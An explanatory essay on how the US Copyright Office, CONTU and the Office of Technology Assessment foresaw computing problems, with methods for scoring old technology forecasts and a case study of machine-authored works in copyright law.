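# How well government technology foresight bodies anticipated computing problems

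## Which public bodies were asked to foresee the problems of computing?

Government technology foresight is the practice of asking a public office, commission or panel what problems a technology may bring, early enough for lawmakers to act. In the United States, three bodies did this for computers between the early 1960s and the mid-1990s. The Copyright Office, a department of the Library of Congress that registers claims to copyright, had to deal with computing because people began sending it programs. The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) was a temporary panel that studied only how computers and photocopiers affected copyright. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a standing office that studied science and technology for the committees of Congress, and computing was one of its many topics. Other federal commissions reported on privacy and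 electronic payments in the 1970s, but they had narrower remits than OTA and did not last as long.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The Copyright Office announces that it will register computer programs |
| 1965 | Its examiners report claims in works made by computers |
| 1967 | The Senate passes a bill for a commission on computers and copyright; the House does not act |
| 1972 | Congress authorises OTA |
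| 1974 | Congress creates CONTU on the last day of the year |
| 1976 | Congress passes a new copyright act and leaves the computer questions to CONTU |
| 1978 | CONTU reports and dissolves |
| 1986 | OTA publishes its study of intellectual property and electronics |
| 1995 | Congress ends OTA's funding and the office closes |

### The Copyright Office

In 1955, Congress gave the Copyright Office money to prepare a complete revision of the 1909 copyright law, a job that took 21 years, as CONTU later recounted in *The Establishment, Mandate, and Activities of the Commission*. No one specially commissioned the office to study computers, and questions about them arrived separately, in the applications it received.

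The first known attempt to register a program came in 1961 from North American Aviation, according to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019). That application was still pending in April 1964, when John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia, sent in two short programs, one on magnetic tape and one that a student newspaper had printed. On 19 May the Office announced its position. It saw two doubtful points. One was whether a program is the "writing of an author" at all. The other was whether a tape or a deck of punched cards counts as a "copy", since the Supreme Court had held in 1908 that a piano roll was not a copy of the music, because no unaided eye could read it. The Office resolved both doubts in the applicant's favour, as was its habit, and set conditions: enough original authorship, publication with a copyright notice, and a deposit that a human being could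 read. It added that its detailed practice would have to grow out of experience. (Three programs from General Dynamics had in fact already slipped through, the earliest in February 1963.)

The Copyright Office gained experience with computer programs slowly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965) recorded 16 programs among some 294,000 registrations in the year to June 1965. One program came on magnetic tape, and the applicant warned that a full print-out would stand about twelve feet high, so the examiners accepted the beginning, the end and a piece from the middle. They had also begun to receive claims in works that computers had made, including an abstract drawing, and asked whether the author was a human being or the machine. They had little time to pursue such questions, because registrations had risen by 30 per cent since 1956 and budgeted posts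 by less than 9 per cent. The division admitted that research and planning were suffering. The Office registered 36 programs the following year, a total that its head, the Register of Copyrights, called "microscopic" in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sixty-Ninth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966).

The Office had only the powers of a registry: it could accept or refuse a claim, and a refused applicant could sue. It had more influence on Congress than those powers suggest, because its staff drafted the revision bill and kept working on it as Congress considered it. When a House subcommittee heard 163 witnesses in 1965, the Office sorted their arguments by topic, and its representatives attended the subcommittee's 51 working sessions in 1966. The Office borrowed the Library's data processing staff to index the 1,930 pages of hearings, and the Register described this as the Office's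 first real experience of using a computer.

### CONTU

By 1967 the copyright revision bills before both houses still did not deal directly with computers, and an adequate study would have delayed the whole law. Senator John McClellan, whose subcommittee handled copyright, proposed giving the problem to a commission. The Senate agreed that October, but the House took no action. Computer users then asked for a three-year moratorium on liability for infringement while a commission did its work. Authors and publishers let it be known that they would try to block the entire revision if it included one. In a 1969 draft, McClellan proposed that the new act leave the law on copyrighted works in computers unchanged while a commission studied what should come next. Congress wanted foresight, but it also wanted to keep a hard problem from holding up the bill. CONTU, the resulting commission, thought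 that its creation may have helped Congress to agree on the revision at all.

The commission was finally created by a rushed bill that also extended expiring copyrights and protected sound recordings against piracy. Both protections were due to lapse on 31 December 1974. *Enrolled Bill S. 3976 Copyright Legislation* (1974), a set of White House papers, includes a letter from the record industry's lawyers urging a quick signature. The letter listed two emergencies in the bill but did not count the commission as one. The Librarian of Congress, L. Quincy Mumford, did argue for the commission, writing that neither the existing law nor the revision bill could handle the conflict between copyright and automated information systems.

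The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-573* (1974) directed the commission, CONTU, to study how people reproduce and use copyrighted works with computers and copying machines, and also "the creation of new works" by such machines. McClellan's 1967 bill did not include that last item. CONTU's *Computers and Copyright* traces it to questions from the mid-1960s and quotes the Register's 1965 report on human and machine authorship, so a question that copyright examiners faced seems to have become part of a federal mandate nine years later.

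The commission had thirteen voting members: four drawn from authors and other copyright owners, four from users of copyrighted works, four from the general public, and the Librarian of Congress. The Register sat with them but had no vote. The commission could hold hearings, take evidence under oath and subpoena witnesses, but it could only recommend changes in the law. It had three years from the date of the act to report, and would cease to exist sixty days after that.

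Ford named the commissioners seven months into the commission's thirty-six-month term, and they first met on 8 October 1975. Congress later extended the term by seven months. Most of the commissioners were lawyers, publishers or librarians, so computer companies first briefed them on the history of computers, their present state and what they might do in future. The commissioners then divided into four subcommittees, on photocopying, software, databases and computer-created works. They paid for outside studies, held hearings from May 1976 and published draft reports for public comment. In their final report of 1978, they proposed specific amendments to the copyright act for programs and databases, but found that works made with computers needed none. CONTU's *The Commission and Its Recommendations* also called for periodic review of any law that followed, because the technology would keep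 changing.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

OTA grew out of a complaint, made by members of Congress from the early 1960s, that the President had the scientific community to advise him while they had to rely on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces this complaint through a decade of hearings. He also finds a separate origin in the work of Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut congressman who worried about pollution and other side effects of technical progress. Daddario's subcommittee took up the idea of "technology assessment" in 1966. Daddario defined it as evaluating the desirable and undesirable impacts of existing and new technologies on society, to anticipate their possible short-term and long-term effects.

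Industry saw this as a threat of regulation, and critics spoke of "technology arrestment". Other members of Congress feared that a new office would take over their authority. The bill's supporters responded by stressing information and playing down control. Kunkle concludes that Congress tightly controlled the office it created in 1972 and made it more of an information service that answered requests than an independent early-warning system.

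By statute, the basic function of the Office of Technology Assessment was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. But only the chair of a congressional committee, the office's governing board, or its director in consultation with that board could request a study. The governing board, called the Technology Assessment Board, had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and the director sat on it without a vote.

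In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair said that the office's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities so that the office could study problems before committees asked about them. Many board members chaired committees themselves and saw the list as competition for a small staff they wanted to work on their own questions. The next director, John Gibbons, looked for a compromise. Blair also said the office never used its subpoena power because, if an agency was slow to hand over data, a board member could threaten a subpoena on behalf of a standing committee.

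The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget that grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. For much of its life Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 or fewer, though temporary appointments brought the total to about 200 by the end. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress also had other research arms. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the General Accounting Office evaluated existing programmes, the Congressional Research Service answered legislative questions quickly, and OTA did the longer and more technical studies.

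### One assessment from request to release

*Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information*, which OTA published in April 1986, is a convenient example because its opening pages list nearly everyone who contributed to it.

Five members of Congress from both parties requested this study, among them Senator Charles Mathias, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on copyright, and Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee. The flow chart in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* places informal conversations with committee members and their staff before any formal request. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes the usual next steps. Staff checked whether they had the resources, whether the office could usefully answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal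 to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

Once a study had approval, OTA appointed an advisory panel. The panel for this study had 21 members, led by Paul Goldstein, a law professor at Stanford. They included Jack Valenti of the Motion Picture Association, Mitchell Kapor of the software company Lotus, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, a state librarian, and Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, who in 1970 had published a sceptical article about copyright in computer programs. OTA wanted the range of their views rather than agreement, and it used the panel to suggest approaches and criticise drafts.

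The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gathered evidence for *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) in several ways. Contractors wrote working papers, and the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White ran two opinion surveys. OTA held seven workshops: one for lawyers, one on economics, three on particular technologies, one for artists and writers, and one for thirteen high-school students, whom staff asked how they saw intellectual property. Staff also talked with over 130 interested people, according to the report. OTA's own employees then wrote the report. In its early years, OTA had relied more on contractors' texts, and Blair recalled that congressional staff could not easily absorb them.

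Outside reviewers then read the draft chapter by chapter. They included officials of the Copyright Office, the Patent and Trademark Office and the State Department, the head of the record industry's association, and the chief counsel of the House subcommittee that would have to write any new law. After the director approved the report, the Board had to authorise its release. The committees that had requested the report received it first, every member of Congress got a summary, and the report then went on public sale. A full assessment generally took one to two years.

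The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) generally set out options in its reports rather than recommending one. Blair said that the office made recommendations in its first assessment, decided that this was a mistake, and from then on described only the likely consequences of each option. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), for which five staff members reviewed eighteen of the office's reports, found that most contained an analysis of the problem and a set of options for Congress.

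Several people took part in more than one of these efforts. Melville Nimmer, CONTU's vice-chairman, attended the legal workshop for the 1986 study. The novelist John Hersey, who had dissented from CONTU's recommendation on software, reviewed several of the study's chapters. Robert Kastenmeier, one of the five members who asked for the study, had led the House sessions on copyright revision in 1966 and sponsored CONTU's extra seven months. George Cary, who helped shape the Copyright Office's policy on programs in 1964, later sat on CONTU. Because the circle of people working on American copyright policy was small, agreement between two of these bodies should not count as independent evidence.

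### Forecasting, foresight and advice

The work of these bodies included three different jobs, which people often group together as "forecasting". Forecasting a technology means estimating what machines will be able to do, at what cost and by when. Foreseeing a problem means identifying who will be hurt, or which rule will stop working, once people use those machines. Advising on a response means setting out what a government could do about the problem.

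The Copyright Office's experience with magnetic tape in 1965 shows the difference on a small scale. Its examiners did not forecast how many programs would arrive on tape, and wrote that they had not known what volume to expect. They did notice a problem, since they could not read the tapes and some applicants were asking for theirs back. They advised the Library to settle a policy on returning tapes within a year. Someone could have predicted tape drive sales accurately without considering the deposit rules.

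Congress asked the three bodies for different mixtures of this work. The Copyright Office mostly noticed problems, one application at a time. CONTU's mandate was chiefly to advise, and its commissioners studied the future of computing only as far as that required. Technology assessment, as the 1972 act describes it, covers all three jobs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the term has no single authoritative definition, but the act's duties include identifying probable impacts, tracing cause and effect "where possible", and comparing alternative programmes.

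Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, doubted that this could be done. He told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies are too complex and interrelated for any committee to work out the direct and indirect effects of a technology. He thought Congress would do better to make polluters pay a fee and let the market respond. Daddario replied that he had no wish to regulate every gadget, and that Congress needed to understand the complicated programmes it was already paying for. His reply addressed the fear of regulation but not Ruff's main point. Ruff also doubted that anyone could determine such effects "even in the past". If he was right about that, it is also hard to establish afterwards whether an assessment was correct.

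## How can one tell whether an old report foresaw a problem?

Ruff was probably right that nobody can trace the whole chain of a technology's effects, but a smaller job is possible. One can take a dated, published statement that named a problem before it had become common or costly, and check it against events one part at a time. Five tests cover most of what a lawmaker would have wanted from it:

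1. Did the authors name the problem that came?
2. Did they have the mechanism right, meaning who would do the harm and how?
3. Did they have the timing right, closely enough for a legislature to use?
4. Did they give the problem its proper weight beside the others in the report?
5. Did they offer something that a government could do?

Suppose a panel had warned in 1970 that by 1980 companies would steal each other's secrets by bribing computer operators to carry off reels of tape, but the large thefts came in the 1990s, over networks. The panel named the problem but had the mechanism and the date wrong, and a government that took its advice would have spent its money on locks for tape rooms. Another panel might have described the mechanism of network theft exactly but given it too little weight, mentioning it only in one line of an appendix that few lawmakers would have read.

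A fair judgement has to count hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a problem that someone predicted and that occurred, a miss is a problem that occurred without anyone predicting it, and a false alarm is a problem that someone predicted but that never occurred.

### The trap of reading backwards

A reader who knows how things turned out can find a sentence that seems prescient in almost any 300-page report. This reflects hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

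An old report can seem to have foreseen more than it did when a prediction is read without its qualifications. One example is the National Bureau of Standards' *Future Information Processing Technology* (1983), a 243-page forecast of computing through 1997. The Bureau was the federal agency that wrote computer standards for the government, and Frederic Withington of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little prepared the main part of the report. Withington wrote that after 1992 some desktop workstations might serve professionals as "personal assistants", but he added in the next sentence that it was unclear where in a network such abilities would sit, "or to what degree they will exist".

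The volume also had several authors, who did not always agree. In a summary, staff of the Department of Agriculture projected chips with up to a million components by 1986. In his own chapter, Withington expected the million-bit memory chip by 1989. The two forecasts concern nearly the same thing, because memory chips of the time had about one transistor per bit. Manufacturers were selling such chips in quantity in 1986, so whether the volume seems accurate or three years too late depends on which passage one quotes. Staff of fifteen agencies also sent in comments, and the Bureau printed some that contradicted the text, so the volume contains opposite opinions on a few points.

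Scoring every checkable prediction in a report removes most of this freedom. The scorer lists the predictions before looking up any outcomes, fixes a rule for what counts as correct, and then marks them all. Some reports make this easier by listing the problems they identify, as OTA did in 1986 with a list of nine.

Even a full list of a report's forecasts includes only what its writers thought of. Withington named versions of CP/M and Unix as the leading candidates for a standard operating system on the new 16-bit microcomputers, and he forecast that they would all survive to 1997. His candidates there did not include MS-DOS, which Microsoft had supplied for IBM's personal computer since 1981 and which took most of the market. Someone scoring his list would mark the guess about CP/M wrong but would not record the omission of MS-DOS. To catch omissions, the scorer also needs a list of later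 events to check against the report.

Vague wording can also make a forecast hard to test. Withington wrote that demand for encryption might decline somewhat in the 1990s because light in an optical fibre is harder to intercept than an electrical signal. He added that satellites might affect this, and that existing cryptographic tools would in any case spread as they became cheaper. It is hard to imagine events in the 1990s that would have contradicted the whole passage. It is fairest to leave such passages out of the count and report how many were left out.

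Finally, a warning may look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the problem. For example, if the Library of Congress took its copyright examiners' advice about returning tapes and applicants stopped complaining, a later reader would find no trouble over tapes and might call the warning a false alarm. Telling a successful warning from a false alarm requires evidence that somebody prepared, and preferably a comparison with a place where nobody did. Without that evidence, the claim that a warning prevented the problem should be given little weight, since anyone can make it about any failed prediction.

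### How often technology forecasts come true

A list of correct forecasts is more informative when one knows how often forecasts of the same kind succeed. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published the best-known collection of forecasts, a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely.

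*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright reached that result. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds separately rated each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", in descending order. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better and were counted as accurate. The four highest-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". Two of the four lowest-rated were about human hibernation.

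Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. He suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its trends of rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967 and continued.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more of their forecasts to come true than did. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found giving each innovation a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. That statement is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means chances between about 17 and 83 per cent. Each of the 100 innovations on the main list should then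 have had a chance above 83 per cent, which would make Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident.

Military forecasts from the 1990s did better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 statements about equipment expected by about 2020, drawn from five sets of writings, including a novel. At least four of ten senior civilian US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, with partial scores allowed. A statement earned a full score if, anywhere in the world by 2020, the equipment was on sale, was in use even experimentally, or had passed its tests as a complete system.

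The average mark was 0.76. Informational statements (sensing, command and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and physical statements (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Of the 38 informational statements, 36 earned at least half marks, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Forecasts about information technology therefore scored higher again, this time with different forecasters and judges.

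There are reasons to discount the 0.76. Kott and Perconti excluded statements too vague to assess and treated conditional forecasts ("possible, if research succeeds") as unconditional. They also did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they admit may be the most serious limitation. The result also depends on the measure. If half marks are enough to pass, 81 per cent of the statements pass. If a statement need only have pointed to a promising line of research, 89 per cent do.

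They also report two earlier studies. In a 1981 exercise on mental health care, forecasters expected nine developments to occur and nine others not to, and by 2011 they had been right about 13 of the 18 (72 per cent). Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty. The other study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and longer ones only 14 per cent.

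The scoring rules probably explain some of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Fye and colleagues required the event to fall within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would need the event to happen between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so they did not penalise forecasters for being far too cautious. That helps most in a field that advances faster than expected. According to the essay *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), projecting the trends of 1966 forward would have predicted far too much progress in most fields and too little in electronics.

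These rates are also for forecasts of machines, not of the problems that machines cause. Kott and Perconti left out how widely armies adopted a technology, because that depends on politics and war as well as engineering, but most of the harms that worry a legislature depend on wide use. The figure for computing is still a useful baseline. If four in five general forecasts about computing came true, a report deserves little credit for predicting that computers would become cheaper and more common, but it does deserve credit for working out whom this would hurt.

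In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doubts that old forecasts can teach us much about accuracy. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of them and found only a few, including those by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. He concluded that these studies shared many of the same faults.

Some old forecasts are too imprecise to check easily. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear enough. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder to check, because the decade in which this happened depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the figures needed to check them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so one cannot tell how confident they were in the forecasts that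 proved wrong. They also often had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their forecasts later.

Muehlhauser also points out that most studies have no baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were. This is a strong objection to using any percentage as a measure of skill. It is a weaker objection to judging a single report, because a later reader can build a rough baseline from the newspapers, trade journals and congressional testimony of the time. A warning that was already common when the report appeared may still have been useful to a committee, but it is weak evidence of foresight.

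### Eight predictions from 1983

The National Bureau of Standards forecast makes a good worked example because Withington gave so many dates and numbers. The table scores eight of his predictions under two rules. Under the lenient rule, a prediction is right if buyers could get at least what he described by the date he gave. Under the strict rule, it must also be within a factor of two on price or performance, or within Fye's 30 per cent window on dates.

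| Prediction | What happened | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million-bit memory chip by 1989 | On sale in quantity in 1986 | Right | Wrong |
| Ordinary memory at $42 to $84 a megabyte in 1997 | Less than $10 | Right | Wrong |
| Disks holding 400 million bits per square inch in 1997 | More than 2 billion | Right | Wrong |
| Disk access in 10 milliseconds in 1997 | About 10 milliseconds to move the head | Right | Right |
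| Supercomputers approaching 100 billion calculations a second by 1997 | More than 1 trillion | Right | Wrong |
| Read-only optical discs in typical desktop machines by 1987 | Common by the mid-1990s | Wrong | Wrong |
| Flat wall televisions coming into general use around 1990 | Still more than $10,000 each in 1997 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Magnetic bubble memory, a type of chip, in small portable devices through 1997 | Almost gone from the market by the early 1990s | Wrong | Wrong |

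Withington gave memory prices in thousandths of a cent per bit. A megabyte is about 8.4 million bits, so his range of 0.5 to 1 for 1997 equals $42 to $84 per megabyte. He forecast the million-bit chip six years ahead. The strict window allows an error of 30 per cent of that time, or 1.8 years, either way. It therefore runs from early 1987 to late 1990, and the chip arrived just before that.

The same eight predictions therefore score five under one rule and one under the other. Eight is too few to grade the whole volume, but the errors have a pattern. When Withington extended an existing trend in electronics or storage density, he got the direction right but was much too cautious about the speed. He himself called his semiconductor forecasts conservative. The one prediction that succeeded under the strict rule was about a mechanical part, the arm that moves a disk's reading head. He was too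 optimistic about products that did not yet have a market. For a legislature, underestimating how soon memory and storage will become cheap is the more dangerous error, because any problem that depends on them will arrive earlier than planned.

The supercomputer prediction was also correct, but the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. Withington correctly thought that such speeds would need many processors working in parallel, but he also thought they would probably need circuits made of something other than silicon. The machine that passed a trillion calculations a second, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, used thousands of ordinary silicon processors. An agency that had trusted his reasoning might have spent its research money on the wrong material.

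The National Bureau of Standards went back to check the forecast, which few forecasters do. For *Future Information Technology* (1984), published sixteen months later, it asked Withington what had changed. The major directions were "still on target", but there were five corrections. IBM had stopped work on superconducting circuits, and bubble memory had not met expectations. Memory prices were falling faster than he had thought, while optical storage and modular computer systems were both coming more slowly. Withington was reviewing his own work and did not count hits and errors, but he caught three of the errors in the table thirteen years before the forecast period ended.

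Those eight predictions are all about products. Withington also warned of some problems, and the five tests fit these better. For example, he wrote that organisations would find it increasingly hard to maintain badly designed old programs, especially those in assembly language, the low-level code that ties a program to one kind of machine. Manufacturers' systems would change, programmers with the old skills would become scarce, and the problem would "eventually become insuperable".

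He identified a real problem and described its mechanism correctly. His timing can't be judged, because he said only "eventually." He overstated the severity, since the Internal Revenue Service was still running assembly-language programs from the 1960s half a century later, though with difficulty and at great expense. He advised buyers who wanted to avoid depending on one manufacturer to write new programs in standard high-level languages, divide them into modules, use international standards for messages between systems, and keep a machine's special functions in software that the buyers could change. A federal agency could have followed all of this advice in 1983 without waiting for Congress.

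## Did they foresee works written by machines?

Copyright in a work belongs initially to its author, so a picture or tune produced largely by a computer raises the question of who, if anyone, its author is. The Copyright Office raised this question in 1965, CONTU answered it in 1978, and OTA rejected CONTU's answer in 1986. Judges and copyright officials have since had to decide real cases, so the five tests can be applied.

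### The examiners' question

Some time before 1965, the Copyright Office's Examining Division received an application to register a piece of music composed by a computer. In the year to June 1965, other applicants claimed copyright in a drawing and several compilations made with computers. The examiners expected more such claims. They could not refuse every work made with a computer, because a manuscript typed on a machine still has an author. They decided that the crucial question was whether a person had conceived the work and used the computer as an instrument, or whether the machine had both conceived and executed it.

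Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, repeated the question in his annual report and defined authorship to include selection and arrangement as well as expression in words, pictures or music. This made it easier for a person to qualify as the author, since someone can let a machine generate material and still choose and order it.

Examiners at the U.S. Copyright Office knew only what applicants put on the form. Their division also warned that many applications might not mention the machine's part, and that it would then register works it would have refused had it known the facts.

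In September 2022, the US Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, without knowing that the pictures came from Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Staff learned this from Kashtanova's social media posts. In February 2023, the Office cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one that covered the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures themselves. A month later, it published guidance telling applicants to disclose AI-generated material and explain what a human had contributed.

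The examiners correctly identified the problem and its mechanism, 57 years before the best-known example. They gave no date and spent two paragraphs on it in a report mostly about workload. They also proposed nothing, although they were revising six application forms that year, including the one for music, and could have considered adding a question about computers. By 1978 the music examiners were asking for details when they knew that a composer had used a computer, but this did not help with applicants who didn't mention it.

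### CONTU's inert instrument

CONTU's *Final Report* covers new works made with computers in about three pages. The commissioners began from the rule that a work needs some original contribution from its author. American courts required very little, and in 1951 a federal appeals court had accepted anything more than a "merely trivial" variation. The commissioners considered a computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that does only what a person directs it to do. They therefore attributed its output to the program, the data and the person running it. In their view, copyright protects a work if a person put at least minimal creative effort into producing it. They thought it obvious that the author is the person "who employs the computer".

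The commissioners used analogies to decide who the author is when several people contribute to a work. If several employees produce a statistical table, their employer is the author, as with any other work made for hire. If a voluntary team produces it, the members are joint authors. Writing the program or supplying the data does not make anyone the author of the result, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of the novel, although the translator needs the novelist's permission. The commissioners concluded that existing law covered these cases and that Congress need not act "at this time".

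CONTU does not seem to have spent long on works written by machines. Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* lists the topics of the commission's meetings. Software, databases and photocopying each dominated several meetings, while the New Works subcommittee's report is listed for two, in November 1976 and April 1978, alongside reports from other subcommittees.

The commission consulted the composer Milton Babbitt, the computer artist Kenneth Knowlton, and two computer scientists, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". CONTU cited a letter from McCarthy for the suggestion that machines with independent creative powers were "too speculative to consider at this time". The letter survives as the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (1978), but in it McCarthy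 held that machines could in principle be creative, though this depended on a good definition of creativity, which his field did not yet have. He added that nobody had a convincing claim that any present machine was "significantly creative". That judgement concerned the machines of 1978 and was no reason to put off the question.

McCarthy spent most of his letter arguing that creativity was the wrong test for copyright. He imagined someone who takes a public telephone directory, runs a public program that re-sorts it by number, and pays each month for the computer time, storage and advertising. This involves no creativity, but he thought the law should protect the result from copying, to reward people for producing useful things. He warned that if the law required creativity, people would add "spurious creativity" to their files and then go to court over whether it was genuine.

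American law took the opposite course in 1991, when the Supreme Court held, in a case about a telephone directory, that labour and expense do not earn a copyright without some creativity. McCarthy's second warning has proved more accurate. An artist who now retouches a generated image partly to register it for copyright is doing roughly what he described.

In CONTU's defence, its advice fitted the machines of its day. The best-known computer music then was the work of Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, whose book the commissioners cited. Hiller and Isaacson had a computer at the University of Illinois generate notes at random and discard those that broke rules of composition. They could not predict which notes would remain, so it was already a stretch to claim that a computer does only what a person directs. But they had written the rules and chosen what to keep, and nobody was likely to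 conclude that the resulting music had no author. Anyone drafting a statute for creative machines in 1978 would have had to guess how they would work and who would run them.

The commissioners gave two tests of authorship, employing the computer and making a minimal creative effort, and mistakenly treated them as if the same person would always meet both. Someone writing with a typewriter does meet both, but someone who has a computer turn one sentence into a finished painting can meet the first while contributing almost nothing to the picture.

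### OTA's reply and the MINSTREL program

OTA took up this weakness in its 1986 study of intellectual property, calling it "misleading" to think of programs as inert, as cameras and typewriters are. OTA wrote that the comparison assumed the answer to the real question, which was whether an interactive program is an instrument or a co-creator. AI researchers disagreed about much but agreed that they were trying to produce output that people would call intelligent if a human had made it. OTA proposed applying the same test to creativity. If a program's output would count as original had a person made it, the rights of the programmer and the user might be hard to separate.

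To show the difficulty, OTA's staff invented a lawsuit. A Programmer has written a music program called MINSTREL and lets a Composer try it, free of charge, "to see what it could do". They sign no licence. The program works in a loop:

1. It picks notes at random from the twelve-tone scale.
2. It combines them into melodies and chords by rules that the Programmer wrote, and stores several finished pieces.
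3. The Composer picks the piece he likes best and improves it.
4. The program builds his changes into its own rules and starts again, so that it gradually "learns" his taste.

The result is a collection called *Etudes for Unaccompanied Computer*. The Composer leaves with a floppy disk, a tape and the sheet music, all of which he owns as physical objects. He licenses the recording to a record company and the score to a publisher, and he and the Programmer end up in court. OTA asked four questions about the case but did not answer them. The questions apply fairly well today to an illustrator who uses an image generator or a writer who uses a text generator.

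| OTA's question | The same question now | Probable answer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the author of MINSTREL after the Composer's changes? | Does a user whose choices help to train the next version own part of it? | No. Ratings and corrections are rarely expression that survives in the program, and the user and the company do not intend to be joint authors |
| Who is the author of the *Etudes*? | Who is the author of the picture? | Nobody, if the user only wrote prompts. The user owns any sufficiently creative changes or arrangement |
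| Does the Composer infringe the Programmer's right to make works based on MINSTREL? | Does the user infringe the company's rights by generating pictures? | Not if the user keeps to the company's terms, which normally allow it |
| Are the *Etudes* themselves a work based on MINSTREL? | Is the picture a work based on the generator's code? | Usually not, because the picture contains none of the code |

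On the second question, the Composer has a stronger claim than many users of image generators, because he changed the music himself and would probably own those changes. His claim to the notes he left alone is much weaker, since he accepted them from a machine that had picked them partly at random. Under current American practice, he might own some bars while nobody owned the rest. OTA did not consider that possibility.

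Contracts have settled much of the third question. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the user whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any". Such terms can determine who holds a right, but they cannot create a copyright in a picture that has no author.

The fourth question has turned into a different dispute. MINSTREL started from random notes, so only two people had a claim to the *Etudes*. A modern generator starts from millions of works by other people, many of whom have sued over the copying of their works into computers. OTA discussed the reuse of existing images and recordings elsewhere in the same chapter, but left the owners of such works out of the lawsuit it described.

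OTA did not say when the problem would arise. Its staff wrote that interactive computing was still the domain of "pioneering artists" with access to enough computing power, so the courts might have some time, but that the questions would become hard to avoid as the techniques became cheap and widely available. This was the right condition, but a committee could not have planned a timetable around it. OTA also warned that if Congress did not settle the matter, the courts would have to, with little guidance and less expertise, and that their rulings would in effect be policy. The courts had so far seen one case on interactivity, in which a company accused of copying a video game argued that each player was a co-author of what appeared on the screen. The judges rejected this argument because much of the display was repetitive and outside the player's control.

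The staff also objected to protecting automatically compiled databases. Copyright is supposed to encourage authors, but a program that compiles facts is "indifferent to legal incentives", so copyright in its output would instead protect the owner's investment in the machine. McCarthy wanted this, and OTA treated it as a large change of purpose that Congress would have to consider openly. For intellectual property as a whole, the chapter set out six options, from relying on the market to writing a separate kind of law.

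### The watch that CONTU asked for

CONTU's commissioners admitted that nobody could predict with certainty how computing would change the creation of works. They recommended that congressional committees and the Copyright Office "continuously monitor" these changes, and that the Office report to Congress any question that needed legislation.

Congress did some of this. Its members asked for OTA's study, and the U.S. Congress' *OTA report on intellectual property rights* (1986) records a joint hearing that the House and Senate copyright subcommittees held on 16 April 1986, the month the study came out. OTA's chapter comes closest to the review CONTU had in mind.

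The Copyright Office kept its rule that an author must be human, but there is much less sign that it continuously watched developments in computer authorship. Its 1984 manual told examiners to refuse works made by random selection or a mechanical process with no human contribution, and the 2014 edition quoted Kaminstein's question from 1965. In February 2020 the Office held a one-day symposium on copyright and AI with the World Intellectual Property Organization. It is hard to find any report to Congress on computer authorship before the broad study that the Office announced in early 2023, when millions of people were already using image and text generators.

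CONTU's commissioners set no date for a review and named no official to carry it out. They asked for a report only if the Office found a problem, so if no report came, Congress could not tell whether the Office had found nothing or had never looked.

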